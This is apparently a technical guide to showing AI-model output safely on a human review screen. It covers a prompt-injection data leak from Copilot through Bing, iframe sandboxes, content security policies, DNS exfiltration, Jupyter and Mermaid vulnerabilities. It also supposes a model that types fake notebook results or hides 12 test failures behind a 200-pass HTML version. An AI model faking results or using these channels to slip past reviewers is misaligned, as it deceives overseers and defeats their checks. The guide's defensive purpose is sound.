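To guard against dangerous HTML, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's finished answer in a `code` element so that the browser would show any markup as text. But the page displayed the answer piece by piece while Copilot was still writing, and treated it as live HTML during that time. The browser requested the picture as soon as the tag arrived, before the wrapper was added and hid the picture.

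The request got around the page's content security policy, which blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a search function that fetches an image from any address included in the request. The victim's browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server with the email title in the address.

The attack in Varonis's worked example stole one email title, which is serious if the title contains a login code. Varonis also warns about files and meeting notes because Copilot could search them, but it describes no attack outside its own research. Microsoft has since fixed the fault.

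Varonis recommends sanitising at the moment of display. On a review screen, the simplest way is to show the answer as escaped text until it is complete, then sanitise it once and display the result. A builder who wants formatted text sooner can sanitise everything received so far each time more text arrives. Sanitising each new piece separately doesn't work, because a tag can begin in one piece and end in the next, and neither half looks dangerous alone.

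The same fault can occur without streaming. When a script parses markup into an element that belongs to the live page, the browser starts loading the markup's images even if the script has not yet displayed the element. Deleting the images after parsing is therefore too late to prevent the requests. DOMPurify parses its input in a separate, inactive document, where nothing loads.

### What the sandbox removes and what each flag restores

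An `iframe` with an empty `sandbox` attribute cannot run scripts, submit forms, open windows, start downloads or replace the page around it. The browser also gives its content an opaque origin, which matches no other origin, even that of the server the content came from, so the content cannot read the viewer's page or its cookies. If a sanitiser misses a script, the sandbox still prevents it from running.

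The builder can restore individual rights by adding flags to the attribute. These are the ones most likely to come up:

| Flag | What it restores | Use on a review screen |
|---|---|---|
| `allow-scripts` | JavaScript, automatic redirects and automatic playback | Only where a renderer needs JavaScript |
| `allow-same-origin` | The content's normal origin | Never together with `allow-scripts` on the viewer's own host |
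| `allow-forms` | Submitting forms | No |
| `allow-popups` | Opening new windows, which keep the sandbox's limits | No |
| `allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox` | New windows without those limits | No |
| `allow-top-navigation` | Replacing the whole review page | No |
| `allow-downloads` | Saving files | No |
| `allow-modals` | Alerts and other dialog boxes | No |

Combining `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` is dangerous when the frame's content comes from the viewer's host. A script in the frame then has the viewer's origin, so it can delete the frame's `sandbox` attribute and reload the frame without the sandbox restrictions.

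The mistake of combining `allow-scripts` with `allow-same-origin` is easiest to make with `srcdoc`, an attribute that holds the frame's content directly, because that content normally takes the origin of the page around it. Willison's *25 posts tagged “iframes”* reproduces the frame from Cerebras Coder, a 2024 demonstration that displays programs written by a language model. The frame uses `srcdoc` with nine sandbox flags, including both of these, so a hostile program could remove the `sandbox` attribute. If the content comes from a separate host with no login, `allow-same-origin` gives it only that host's origin, which is much less useful to an attacker.

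Sandbox flags tend to accumulate as users ask for missing features. GitLab's *Add allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox to render_iframe, and rationale* adds a flag so that people can click the title of an embedded YouTube video to open it in a new window. GitLab, a website for storing and discussing code, limits these embeds to sites that an administrator has approved. A model's output on a review screen has no such approval, so the same flag would let a hostile document open an unrestricted page.

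Even with an empty `sandbox` attribute, a document can draw anything inside its frame, including a fake sign-in form. The viewer should therefore put a clear border around the frame and keep its own warnings and buttons outside it. Links in the document still work, and so do requests to outside servers unless a content security policy blocks them.

### A strict content security policy

The following policy suits a finished document that needs no scripts. In practice, the server sends it as a single-line header with the frame's content. The name `review.example` stands for the viewer's own host.

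```text
Content-Security-Policy:
  sandbox;
  default-src 'none';
  img-src data:;
  style-src 'unsafe-inline';
  base-uri 'none';
  form-action 'none';
  frame-ancestors https://review.example
```

- `sandbox` applies the same limits as the empty attribute. They now hold even if the reviewer opens the document in its own tab.
- `default-src 'none'` blocks every kind of resource that the policy doesn't mention separately. This covers scripts, fonts, video, nested frames and connections opened by scripts.
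- `img-src data:` allows only pictures whose content is inside the document itself.
- `style-src 'unsafe-inline'` allows styling written in the document and blocks style sheets from other addresses. The name is a warning about pages that contain something to protect. In an isolated frame, styling can rearrange only the document, and the other directives stop it from fetching pictures.
- `base-uri 'none'` prevents the document from changing the address against which the browser resolves its shorter, relative addresses.
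- `form-action 'none'` blocks forms from sending data. `default-src` doesn't cover forms, so they need a directive of their own.
- `frame-ancestors` names the only site that may show this page in a frame.

Blocking fonts is useful because a font determines what each character looks like. A document with its own font could display a 7 wherever the text contains a 1.

A frame that has to run a renderer such as Mermaid needs two changes:

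```text
  sandbox allow-scripts;
  script-src https://static.example/diagram-renderer/;
```

The browser then runs only script files from that folder and still blocks scripts written in the document. The folder should contain only the renderer.

Willison found that a builder can also put a policy in a `meta` tag at the top of a frame's content, and that the browser enforces it even if a later script tries to alter the tag. This works without a separate host, but browsers ignore `sandbox` and `frame-ancestors` in a `meta` tag, so the header is better when the builder controls the server. Another of his experiments detects each blocked connection and shows the user a prompt to allow that site. Such a prompt should not appear on a review screen, because a hostile document could trigger it and the reviewer might allow the connection.

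The viewer's own page needs a policy too. As the Bing example shows, each host in that policy should be checked for whether it can fetch an address that somebody else supplies. This includes the viewer's own host if it has an image proxy or produces link previews.

### What the policy does not stop

Content security policies have no directive for name lookups. Before contacting a website, a browser looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and a page can request this lookup in advance. The lookup reaches a name server run by the domain's owner, so a page can send the owner data in the host name even if the browser never connects to the site.

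A full host name can have 253 characters, with at most 63 between dots. If the attacker's own domain and the dots take up 17, then 236 remain for data. Host names do not distinguish capitals from small letters, so a convenient encoding uses 32 symbols, or 5 bits per character:

236 characters × 5 bits = 1,180 bits, or about 147 bytes

That is enough for four secret keys of 32 bytes each in one lookup.

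The frame's policy restricts what the document loads but not where the frame navigates, so if the reviewer clicks a link, the browser contacts the new address. The `frame-src` directive in the viewer's own policy can limit where the frame goes, but a builder should test this in the browsers the reviewers use. With `allow-scripts`, a hostile script that runs can navigate the frame without a click. It may also be able to make connections through WebRTC, the browser's system for video calls, because `connect-src`, the directive for script connections, does not cover it.

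Browsers also have flaws in the code that enforces these rules. Serving the frame from a separate domain helps limit the damage, because browsers can then run its content in a different operating-system process. Anthropic chose this for Artifacts, the feature of its Claude assistant that displays programs written by the model. Willison quotes its developers as saying they use sandboxed frames with "full-site process isolation" and strict content security policies.

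Network access therefore has to be restricted outside the browser as well. The reviewer's browser can run on a dedicated or virtual machine behind a firewall that permits connections only to the review server. The machine's DNS resolver should resolve only that server's name and refuse all other lookups without forwarding them. Data then can't leave through a lookup, a click or a browser flaw, provided that the review server doesn't forward requests itself. This setup is less convenient for reviewers, who have to check a report's references on another machine.

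### How GitLab isolated its diagrams

GitLab displays Mermaid diagrams and Jupyter notebooks that its users write, so it faces much the same problem as a review screen. In GitLab's *FY22Q4 OKR*, a planning document, an employee noted that Mermaid had caused many cross-site scripting flaws and that notebook rendering had recently caused another. The proposal was to draw the content in a sandboxed frame instead of relying on fixes for individual flaws. Mermaid has a sandbox setting, but GitLab built its own frame and hoped to reuse it for other formats.

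GitLab's *Render GFM Mermaid diagrams in a sandboxed iframe* describes the result. Each diagram gets its own frame, and the drawing works as follows:

1. GitLab's page creates a sandboxed frame that loads a small drawing page.
2. When the frame has loaded, the outer page sends it the diagram's source with `postMessage`, a browser function for passing messages between pages.
3. The drawing page runs Mermaid and draws the diagram.
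4. It sends the diagram's size back in another message.
5. The outer page adjusts the frame to that size.

The drawing page is on GitLab's own host, but the sandbox gives it a different origin. If Mermaid lets a script through, the script runs inside the frame and cannot reach the user's GitLab session. The developer tried attack files from two earlier flaw reports, and no script ran in GitLab's own page. That is a small test, but the sandbox's protection does not depend on recognising particular attacks.

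Messages need their own rules because they are the only remaining channel between the frame and the viewer. Messages from all sandboxed frames with opaque origins have the origin "null", so the viewer cannot tell these frames apart by origin and has to check which frame sent each message. When the viewer sends a message, it cannot name an opaque origin as the recipient, so whatever page is in the frame at that moment can read the message. The message should therefore contain the diagram's source but no login token or other secret.

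The viewer should accept only a width and a height from the sandboxed frame, and only within fixed limits. If a hostile diagram could set its height to 1,000,000 pixels, it would push the warnings below it far out of sight. With a limit of 1,500 pixels, the reviewer gets a scroll bar instead.

The drawing page also needs protection when somebody opens it outside its frame, because it would otherwise have the host's normal origin. The `sandbox allow-scripts` directive in its policy prevents this.

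GitLab shipped the Mermaid frame to its customers, but its plan included using the frame for notebooks only as an optional goal. The change broke the button for copying a diagram, and speed and layout still needed work. In its review, the team wrote that it would have found some of the difficulties earlier with a more elaborate prototype.

A more serious problem appeared in May 2026, when a user reported on GitLab that every Mermaid diagram they opened on gitlab.com showed "Syntax error in text". The diagrams were valid, and Mermaid's command-line tool drew them correctly on the user's own computer. The browser's log showed that the content security policy had blocked two of the renderer's own script files. Mermaid loads parts of its code only when it needs them, and the user suspected that a recent tightening of the policy had left those files out. The user also mentioned a related fault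 on customers' own servers, where the frame's null origin conflicted with another security header.

On a review screen, that error message would make a fault in the viewer look like the model's mistake. A reviewer might reject good work, or get used to ignoring syntax errors. The viewer should show different errors for a renderer that fails to load and a document that fails to parse, and offer the source in both cases. Packing the renderer into a single file would also make the policy simpler to write and harder to break.

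### Which questions each method answers

The table applies the six questions to a sanitiser with a short allow-list, a frame with an empty `sandbox` attribute, the script-free policy without its `sandbox` directive, and a network block outside the browser.

| Question | Sanitiser | Sandboxed frame | Content security policy | Network block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run the author's instructions? | No, unless the document bypasses it | No | No | Yes |
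| Does it send an outbound request? | Only if the list permits elements that load addresses | Yes | Not for images, fonts or styles, but lookups and navigation remain | None that reaches an outside server |
| Does it read files or session data? | No, unless the document bypasses it | No | Not by script | Yes, but the data cannot leave through the network |
| Does it change or cover the screen? | Only if the list permits styling | Only inside the frame | Yes | Yes |
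| Does it act on a click? | Only if the list permits links or forms | Links still work inside the frame | Links still work, forms do not | Links to outside sites fail |
| Does it exhaust the machine? | Yes, unless the viewer limits size first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

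## Jupyter notebooks: reading saved results without running code

A Jupyter notebook stores its results alongside the code, so a colleague or reviewer can read them without running anything, provided the viewer treats the file as data.

### What the file contains

A notebook file is written in JSON, a text format for lists and labelled values, and most of it is a list of cells. *Module nbformat*, from the documentation for JupyterLab, the main notebook interface, lists three types: code cells, Markdown cells for notes, and raw cells. Each code cell also holds its saved outputs, which may be printed text, error messages, or richer results such as tables or charts.

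A richer result usually comes in several versions. According to the Jupyter project, the file labels each version with its MIME type, also called a media type. The example in IPython's *The Jupyter Notebook Format* has the same output as both plain text and a PNG. A viewer picks one version to display.

A short code cell with one output looks like this:

```json
{
  "cell_type": "code",
  "execution_count": 7,
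  "source": "accuracy(model, test_set)",
  "outputs": [{
    "output_type": "execute_result",
    "execution_count": 7,
    "data": {
      "text/plain": "0.97",
      "text/html": "<b>0.97</b>"
    },
    "metadata": {}
  }],
  "metadata": {}
}
```

The execution count is the number that appears in brackets beside a cell, and it shows the order in which the cells ran.

### The kernel, and how a saved result can reach it

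A notebook's code runs in a separate process called the kernel. According to Nizry's *More than just data*, a report from the security company Sonar, the notebook interface sends the code to the Jupyter server, which passes it to the kernel for that programming language. Opening a notebook may start a kernel, but it does not run the cells. The interface reads the file and displays them, leaving the code as text until somebody runs it.

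Opening a notebook is risky because of its saved outputs. A saved HTML output can contain JavaScript, and if the interface lets that script run, it runs in the same page as the buttons that execute code. A core developer quoted in fecon236's *Security of Jupyter notebooks* (2018) explains that the reviewer can't see such a script and that it can send code to the kernel to execute. A malicious output could therefore run Python on the reviewer's computer even if the reviewer never ran a cell.

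### How Jupyter decides what to trust

Jupyter has a set of trust rules to stop code from running just because somebody opened a notebook they did not write. They work as follows:

1. When a user runs a notebook and saves it, the server computes a signature from the file's contents and a secret key. It stores the signature in a database that only this user can write to.
2. When somebody opens a notebook, the server computes the signature again and looks for it in that person's database.
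3. If it finds a match, the interface trusts the saved outputs and lets their HTML and JavaScript work.
4. If it finds no match, the interface sanitises the HTML and does not run the JavaScript.
5. The interface sanitises Markdown cells in both cases, because Jupyter never trusts HTML or JavaScript in them.
6. When the user saves the notebook again, the server signs it only if no untrusted output remains.

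The signature depends only on the notebook's contents and the key, so once a user has trusted a notebook, an identical copy opens as trusted, even if it is a fresh download.

Jupyter sums up the rules in the question "Did the current user do this?" The answer can mislead a reviewer when a coding agent works on the reviewer's laptop under the reviewer's account, and runs and saves a notebook through the reviewer's Jupyter server. Under these rules, the signature goes into the reviewer's database, and the notebook later opens as trusted. The model and the reviewer therefore need separate accounts. They also shouldn't share a signature database, although Jupyter suggests sharing one for convenience when people work on the same notebooks.

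The rules govern running code, so they cover only some of the six questions. They do not forbid external images, so a builder should assume that even an untrusted notebook can send an outbound request when opened.

### What the trust button does

The "Trust Notebook" command computes a signature for the file as it stands and adds it to the user's database, without checking what the file contains. From then on, any JavaScript in the saved outputs can run whenever that user opens the file.

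Re-running the cells gives the model's code the reviewer's rights, although it looks more careful because it replaces the model's saved outputs with new ones. Jupyter allows code to do anything once a user decides to run it. It also trusts every output from the current session, so if the model's code writes an HTML output with a script in it, that script runs too.

marimo, another notebook program, has a simpler rule. Its notebooks are Python files, and marimo's *Security* page explains that the editor parses a file on opening but does not execute it. The editor sanitises everything it shows until the user runs the first cell, and trusts the outputs that follow. A reviewer who runs one harmless-looking cell has therefore already switched the protection off for the rest of the session.

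marimo can also run a notebook as a web application, and in that mode it sanitises nothing. Its `--untrusted` option is more useful for review because it opens the notebook inside a container, with a temporary copy of a local file. The files around the notebook need care as well. marimo removes risky settings from the notebook itself but follows most of those in the project's configuration file, and advises people to open notebooks only from projects they trust. A reviewer should copy the notebook out of the model's project folder first.

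### Where the rules failed

Jupyter's rules depend on the sanitiser, and the public advisories from 2021 to 2026 include several ways around it.

Two flaws from 2021 could be exploited just by getting a user to open an untrusted notebook. NVD's *CVE-2021-32798* describes one in the classic Jupyter Notebook interface, which used an outdated version of Google's Caja sanitiser with a publicly known bypass. NVD's *CVE-2021-32797* describes the other, in JupyterLab, which failed to sanitise one attribute of HTML forms. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-32798 log* and *CVE-2021-32797 log* (2021) list the versions that fixed them.

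Markdown cells can be used for attacks, although the core developer called them safe in 2018 because Jupyter sanitises them even in trusted notebooks. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2535* (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2536* (2026), which republish two advisories from 2024, both describe such attacks. The second involves DOM clobbering, in which an element without any script takes a name that the page's own scripts use and so changes what they do. The fix made the sanitiser stricter, which can spoil the display of some Markdown. OSV mentions a setting that restores the old behaviour, but a review screen should not use it.

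Two flaws in 2026 came from JupyterLab's command linker, which lets a button in a document start one of the program's commands. According to OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026), the sanitiser kept the two attributes that name the command, and JupyterLab acted on any click without checking where the button came from. A saved output could therefore show a convincing button that ran code or deleted files, even if the kernel was not running when the notebook opened. A user might notice the code running and stop it, but the deletion could happen silently. GCVE's *GHSA-RCH3-82JR-F9W9* (2026) describes a second attack that used the same feature to steal the token that logs a user in to the server.

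The first of these attacks used a harmless-looking attribute that JupyterLab's own code acts on, without getting any script past the sanitiser. An allow-list for a review screen therefore has to exclude every attribute that the viewer's scripts react to, and a general-purpose sanitiser cannot identify those attributes. Jupyter's *Security releases* announces the fixes for both flaws, and the new versions also let an administrator switch the command linker off.

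Published assessments of a 2025 link flaw differ because they concern different programs. Links inside mathematical formulas lacked an attribute that separates the new page from the one that opened it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59842* (2025) records the maintainers' view that this had no impact on default installations. Nizry found that in JupyterLab Desktop, which runs as an ordinary application, clicking such a link replaced the notebook with the attacker's page in the same window. That page could obtain the local server's login token, which let the attacker upload a new notebook, mark it as trusted and run its code. Nizry also reported that the desktop version would get no more security updates, but Jupyter has since published a patched release after a two-year gap.

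Converting a notebook to a web page doesn't avoid these problems. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-32862* (2022) lists sixteen ways to inject HTML through nbconvert, Jupyter's conversion tool. The injected HTML could run scripts on a site that serves the converted pages. Two later flaws put the machine doing the conversion at risk. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2229* (2026), a crafted attachment name made nbconvert write a file outside its output folder. In CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-39378*, an image reference made it copy private files into the finished page. The second flaw works only if image embedding is turned on, and it is off by default, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39378*.

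The table lists these flaws and three others: a token leak (OSV's *GHSA-44cc-43rp-5947*, 2024), Nizry's finding in the notebook plugin for JetBrains code editors, and the same new-tab problem with SVG files in JupyterLab's image viewer (Debian's *CVE-2026-73415*).

| Flaw | Trigger | Effect | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-32797 | Opening a notebook in JupyterLab | Runs code | JupyterLab 3.1.4 | Arch Linux |
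| CVE-2021-32798 | Opening a notebook in Jupyter Notebook | Runs code on the user's computer | Notebook 6.4.1 | Arch Linux |
| CVE-2021-32862 | Serving a notebook that nbconvert turned into HTML | Can run scripts on the site | nbconvert 6.5.1 | Ubuntu |
| CVE-2024-22420 | Opening a notebook with Markdown cells | Reads the user's data and acts as the user | JupyterLab 4.0.11 | OSV |
| CVE-2024-22421 | Clicking a link, with an older Jupyter server | May leak login tokens | JupyterLab 3.6.7 and 4.0.11 | OSV |
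| CVE-2024-43805 | Opening a notebook with Markdown cells | Reads the user's data | Stricter sanitiser settings | OSV |
| CVE-2025-59842 | Clicking a link in a formula | Runs code through JupyterLab Desktop | JupyterLab 4.4.8, Desktop 4.6.2-1 | MITRE, Jupyter |
| CVE-2026-25847 | Visiting a hostile website with a notebook open in a JetBrains editor | Runs code in the worst case | PyCharm 2025.3.2 | Nizry |
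| CVE-2026-39377 | Converting a notebook | Writes files outside the output folder | nbconvert 7.17.1 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-39378 | Converting a notebook with image embedding on | Copies private files into the page | nbconvert 7.17.1 | CERT.hr |
| CVE-2026-40171 | Clicking a button in a notebook | Steals the login token and takes over the account | Notebook 7.5.6, JupyterLab 4.5.7 | GCVE |
| CVE-2026-42557 | Clicking a button in a notebook | Runs code or deletes files | Notebook 7.5.6, JupyterLab 4.5.7 | OSV |
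| CVE-2026-73415 | Opening an SVG from the image viewer in a new tab | Runs code on the server | JupyterLab 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 | Debian |

Most attacks that begin with a notebook need either a live Jupyter interface or a converted web page. A viewer that offers neither would have avoided those attacks, even before anyone discovered them.

### Results that the code never produced

Even a viewer without any of these flaws can mislead a reviewer, because a saved output is only text in a file. The 0.97 in the cell shown earlier may come from running the code, or the model may have typed it, and the file would be the same either way. The model can also type the execution counts, so a sequence of 1, 2, 3 doesn't prove that the cells ran in that order, or at all.

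A trust signature doesn't prove that a notebook's saved results came from the code shown, since Jupyter will sign any contents that a user declares trusted. Results can also be wrong by accident. If a model edits a cell after running it and doesn't rerun it, the old result stays under the new code.

Re-running the code shows whether it produces the saved result, but not whether the calculation is right, so the reviewer still has to read the code. A cell that just prints 0.97, for example, will match its saved output every time. Some genuine results also change from run to run, for example when a program uses random numbers or a different version of a library. The reviewer should decide how much difference is acceptable before seeing the new result.

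### One output with four versions

The versions of a single output can also contradict each other, because nothing in the format forces them to match. Suppose a model runs 200 tests on a program it has written and saves the result in four forms:

| Media type | What this version contains |
|---|---|
| `text/html` | A table with 200 passes and 0 failures, and a picture from an outside address |
| `image/svg+xml` | A chart with 0 failures, and a script |
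| `image/png` | A chart with 12 failures |
| `text/plain` | "188 passed, 12 failed" |

A viewer normally displays the richest version it can. Here, JupyterLab would show the HTML, sanitised if the notebook is untrusted, although the order of preference can differ between viewers and an extension can change it. The reviewer sees a perfect result. An automatic checker probably reads the plain text, which is easiest to parse, and finds 12 failures. If the contents were swapped, the checker would pass a notebook with failures, and a person might never look at it.

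A review viewer should show the PNG and the plain text together so that the reviewer can see any differences between them. In this case, both show the 12 failures. The viewer should also indicate that HTML and SVG versions exist and let the reviewer read their source as text.

The checker has to read the same versions as the reviewer. It can also compare the numbers in the HTML with those in the plain text, which here would reveal the difference between 0 and 12. A mismatch is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't always a sign of deceit, because the text version often leaves out rows of a large table and may show only a label with the picture's size in place of a chart.

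After approval, the system should delete the HTML and SVG versions from the copy it sends on. Otherwise a colleague who opens the approved notebook in JupyterLab will see 200 passes.

### A procedure for the review screen

1. **Read the file as data.** A small program parses the JSON, takes out the cells and rejects files above a fixed size. The review machine has no kernel and no Jupyter server, so a click in the document can't start any code through them.
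2. **Show code cells as escaped text.** The viewer has no run button and no trust button.
3. **Show Markdown cells as source,** or pass them through a sanitiser with a short allow-list that permits no outside images.
4. **From each output, show only the PNG and the plain text.** Printed text and error messages count as plain text, but the viewer should first remove the control codes that terminals use for colours. It should also check that each PNG decodes properly and is not too large.
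5. **List everything left out,** with its type and size. An interactive chart may have no PNG version at all, and the reviewer then needs to know that something is missing. The model can supply a PNG on request.
6. **Label every result "saved, not re-run".** A reviewer who has read fifty genuine results can easily forget that the next one might not be.
7. **Re-run the notebook if a decision depends on the result.** The system deletes the saved outputs, runs all the cells from the top on a disposable machine, and compares the new results with the old ones.

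In the last step, the viewer must also treat the new outputs as untrusted. Jupyter would trust them because the user ran the code, but the model wrote that code and so controls what the outputs contain. The viewer should again display only their PNG and plain-text versions.

A notebook can't always be re-run, because it may need days of computing time or data that the disposable machine doesn't have. The label then stays on the result, and the reviewer has to decide whether to accept the result without verifying it.

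This procedure is stricter than that of most notebook viewers. According to its *Security model*, jupyter-kit, a library that displays notebooks on web pages, also treats code as inert text and leaves execution off unless a developer installs it. But it still renders sanitised HTML and SVG. A builder whose reviewers need formatted tables could place the HTML in a sandboxed frame with a strict content security policy, as GitLab considered doing for its notebooks. The reviewer should still have the plain text beside it, because a table can contain false numbers even when the frame stops scripts.

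## Mermaid diagrams: short text that becomes live web content

A Mermaid diagram usually arrives as a few lines of words and arrows. The markup appears only when the Mermaid JavaScript library draws the diagram in the browser, whereas any dangerous markup in a notebook is already in the saved file. Searching a diagram's source for suspicious tags therefore catches only part of the problem, and the builder also has to know what the library does with each part of the text.

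### From text to SVG

This harmless diagram uses the five features that matter most for security:

```text
---
config:
  fontFamily: Georgia
---
flowchart LR
  load["Load <b>sales</b> data"] --> test["Run tests"]
  test --> team
  team@{ img: "https://example.org/logo.png", label: "Data team" }
  classDef passed fill:#ddffdd
  class test passed
  click load "https://example.org/data"
```

The block at the top changes Mermaid's settings, in this case the font. Below it, one label contains HTML, one box shows a picture from a web address, a class definition colours a box green, and the last line turns a box into a link.

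The source code of Mermaid 11.0.0 shows how the library draws such a diagram at its default security level:

1. It separates the settings from the rest of the text and applies them.
2. It checks the length of the remaining text. Above 50,000 characters, unless the builder has set another limit, it draws a box with an error message instead.
3. It adds a temporary element to the page as a place to draw.
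4. The parser turns the text into a list of boxes, arrows and styles.
5. Mermaid compiles the styles and puts them in a style element.
6. The layout code works out positions and draws the shapes and labels.
7. Mermaid reads the drawing back as text and passes it through DOMPurify.
8. It removes the temporary element and returns the SVG text, along with a function that attaches click behaviour.

The page that called Mermaid then inserts the SVG, usually inline. The author's words have by now reached several places where a browser treats them as more than words:

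| Part of the diagram | Where it ends up | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Label | HTML inside a `foreignObject` element, or plain SVG text if HTML labels are off | Formatting and pictures, and scripts if the cleaning fails |
| Class definition | A rule in a style element | Changed colours, hidden shapes, requests for background images |
| Link | A link around a box | A visit to the author's address after a click |
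| Image shape | The address of a picture | A request without a click |
| Settings | Fonts, colours and the handling of labels | Changes to how Mermaid processes everything else |

Mermaid calls DOMPurify only after drawing the diagram in the live page, so the browser may already have requested an external image. Something similar happened in Microsoft's Copilot when an answer appeared before its wrapper. Cleaning earlier would not be enough, because DOMPurify's default settings keep external images and ordinary links.

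Mermaid puts the diagram's identifier in front of every style rule, so that a rule about green boxes applies only inside that diagram. This works as long as the diagram's author can't write a value that breaks out of its rule. In a comment in the 11.0.0 code, a developer wrote that such values need sanitising, asked where the function for it was, and proposed to "refactor so that it's always sanitized". In 2026 this was found to be a gap in the protection.

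### The four security levels

The builder uses Mermaid's `securityLevel` setting to choose how far to trust a diagram. The first two columns after the name are based on Mermaid's documentation, and the last is based on the 11.0.0 source code.

| Level | HTML in the text | Clicks | DOMPurify on the finished drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strict` (default) | Mermaid encodes the tags, so they appear as text | Disabled | Yes |
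| `antiscript` | Allowed, except script elements | Enabled | Yes |
| `loose` | Allowed | Enabled | No |
| `sandbox` | Goes into a sandboxed frame that runs no JavaScript | May not work fully | No |

Mermaid's usage guide for version 11.0.0 still calls the sandbox level a beta feature. It leaves other levels to site owners who are "taking responsibility for the diagram source security". Nobody can take that responsibility for a hostile model's diagrams, so a review screen should never use `loose` or `antiscript`.

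The description of `strict` covers HTML tags and clicks, but not class definitions, image shapes or fonts. It is also unclear whether "click functionality" includes a plain link to a web address, so a builder should test that with a harmless link.

A diagram could get around any level if its own settings block could change the level. To prevent this, Mermaid keeps a list of settings that only the host page can change. By default it contains these six:

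- `secure`, which is the list itself
- `securityLevel`
- `startOnLoad`, which makes Mermaid draw diagrams as soon as the page loads
- `maxTextSize`
- `suppressErrorRendering`, which stops Mermaid from drawing its own error pictures
- `maxEdges`, the highest permitted number of connections

This is a block-list, and it has the same weakness as one in a sanitiser. A diagram can change any setting left off the list, including fonts, theme colours and HTML labels.

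### How the default level failed in 2026

In May 2026, three advisories described ways for a diagram to affect the page around it. All three have a severity score of 5.3 out of 10.

The first flaw was in class definitions. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41148* (2026), Mermaid accepted everything up to the end of the line as a style value and put it into the style element without cleaning it. A diagram's author could end Mermaid's rule early and begin a new one that applied to the whole page. According to the record, this could be used to deface the page, track readers through URLs in the styles, and read the attributes of other elements.

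The settings block led to a similar result. OSV's *GHSA-87f9-hvmw-gh4p* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-41159, describes how the two font settings and `themeCSS`, a setting for extra styles, let style rules apply outside the diagram under Mermaid's default configuration. None of these three settings was on the locked list. The advisory also mentions font definitions, which always apply to the whole page. If a diagram redefined the font the viewer uses for its own results, the reviewer could see a wrong digit outside the diagram.

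The third flaw affected state diagrams, which show the stages a process can be in. OSV's *CVE-2026-41149* (2026) describes HTML that escaped from the SVG into the page, again under the default configuration. According to the record, cross-site scripting was impossible because Mermaid still removed script tags. However, an attacker could show a false notice or sign-in form without a script.

Mermaid's developers fixed all three in versions 10.9.6 and 11.15.0. The text of CVE-2026-41148 gives 11.12.0 as the last affected 11.x version, but its detailed list includes 11.13.0 and 11.14.0, so a builder should treat every 11.x version before 11.15.0 as vulnerable.

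The next two advisories followed on 6 August 2026. They concern newer types of diagram, and they attack the program that does the drawing.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-71437 Detail* (2026), Mermaid versions from 11.5.0 let an architecture diagram cause prototype pollution. In JavaScript, almost every object looks up missing properties on one shared object, called the prototype. If a program writes a property there by mistake, every object without its own version appears to have it. This could happen in Mermaid because it used the name of a group in the diagram as a property name without checking it.

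Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-71437* reproduces the GitHub advisory for Mermaid. The diagram's author can choose the property's name, but its value is always "horizontal" or "vertical". The advisory concludes that the flaw is "not directly exploitable for remote code execution" because the author cannot inject an object or a function, but it warns that settings could be corrupted and checks bypassed.

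Red Hat describes the flaw in more serious terms in *CVE-2026-71437*, saying it could allow arbitrary code execution and let an attacker take control of the application. But Red Hat's statement about its own products rules out direct remote code execution. The two accounts agree if the more serious description refers to an application with a second weakness that uses the injected word in a dangerous way. The GitHub advisory is the better guide to what the flaw does alone because it explains exactly what an author can write to the prototype.

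A bypassed check is enough to do harm on a review screen. Suppose the viewer shows a green badge beside every item whose `approved` property counts as true, and items still waiting for review have no such property. If a hostile diagram writes `approved` to the prototype, the viewer's script reads the word "horizontal" as the `approved` value of every waiting item. JavaScript counts any non-empty text as true, so all of them get the badge. The script should check for the exact value `true` on the item itself, and the server should keep the real record of approvals.

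The other August flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-71439* (2026), involved radar diagrams, which plot values on axes around a centre. From version 11.6.0, Mermaid accepted any number of ticks, the marks along the scale, and a very large number could make the page hang until it ran out of memory. Mermaid's text limit didn't prevent this, because the number one billion takes only ten characters to write.

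| Flaw | What the author controls | Fixed in | Does the advisory offer `sandbox` as a workaround? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41148 | Class definitions | 10.9.6 and 11.15.0 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-41149 | Class definitions in state diagrams | 10.9.6 and 11.15.0 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-41159 | Font and theme settings | 10.9.6 and 11.15.0 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-71437 | The name of a group | 11.16.1 | No, it knows of no workaround |
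| CVE-2026-71439 | The number of ticks | 11.16.1 | No |

### What Mermaid's sandbox isolates

The advice on the two August flaws does not include the sandbox level, and the source code suggests why. Mermaid places the elements it draws in a sandboxed frame, but its drawing code runs outside that frame, although the documentation describes all rendering as taking place inside it.

In version 11.0.0, the host page's script still reads the settings, parses the text and works out the layout. It creates the shapes inside a temporary frame, then takes out the finished SVG and puts it into a second frame for display. Mintlify's *rendering options*, a hosted copy of Mermaid's documentation, also describes wrapping the SVG in a frame in this mode.

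The arrangement is a reasonable defense against bad markup. A style rule that escapes the diagram can change only the frame, and a script in a label can't run. But it doesn't protect the viewer from flaws in the parser, which uses the viewer's objects and runs in its origin. Prototype pollution in the parser therefore affects the viewer too, and a parser that hangs also freezes the viewer's buttons. If an attacker can make the parser run code, that code can press the approve button, even at sandbox level.

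GitLab, by contrast, sends the diagram's source to the frame and parses and draws it there, so the parser is isolated as well. A polluted prototype then affects only the objects in the frame. The viewer should create a new frame for every diagram, because a prototype polluted by one diagram would otherwise remain polluted for the next.

Freezing is harder to contain. A browser normally runs a page's scripts one at a time, so if a viewer draws diagrams in its own page, a timer meant to stop a runaway drawing can't fire until the drawing finishes. If the viewer instead draws them in a frame from a different site, and the browser gives that frame a separate process, the viewer stays responsive and can delete the frame after, say, five seconds. The builder should test this with a slow diagram, since the browser controls how pages are divided among processes.

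Mermaid's display frame has two further gaps:

- **Clicks.** In version 11.0.0, Mermaid gives the frame permission to open new windows and to replace the whole page after a click. A link in a diagram could therefore swap the review screen for a copy of its sign-in page.
- **Requests.** The level limits the damage from CVE-2026-41148 to the frame, but the tracking requests that the record mentions need a content security policy.

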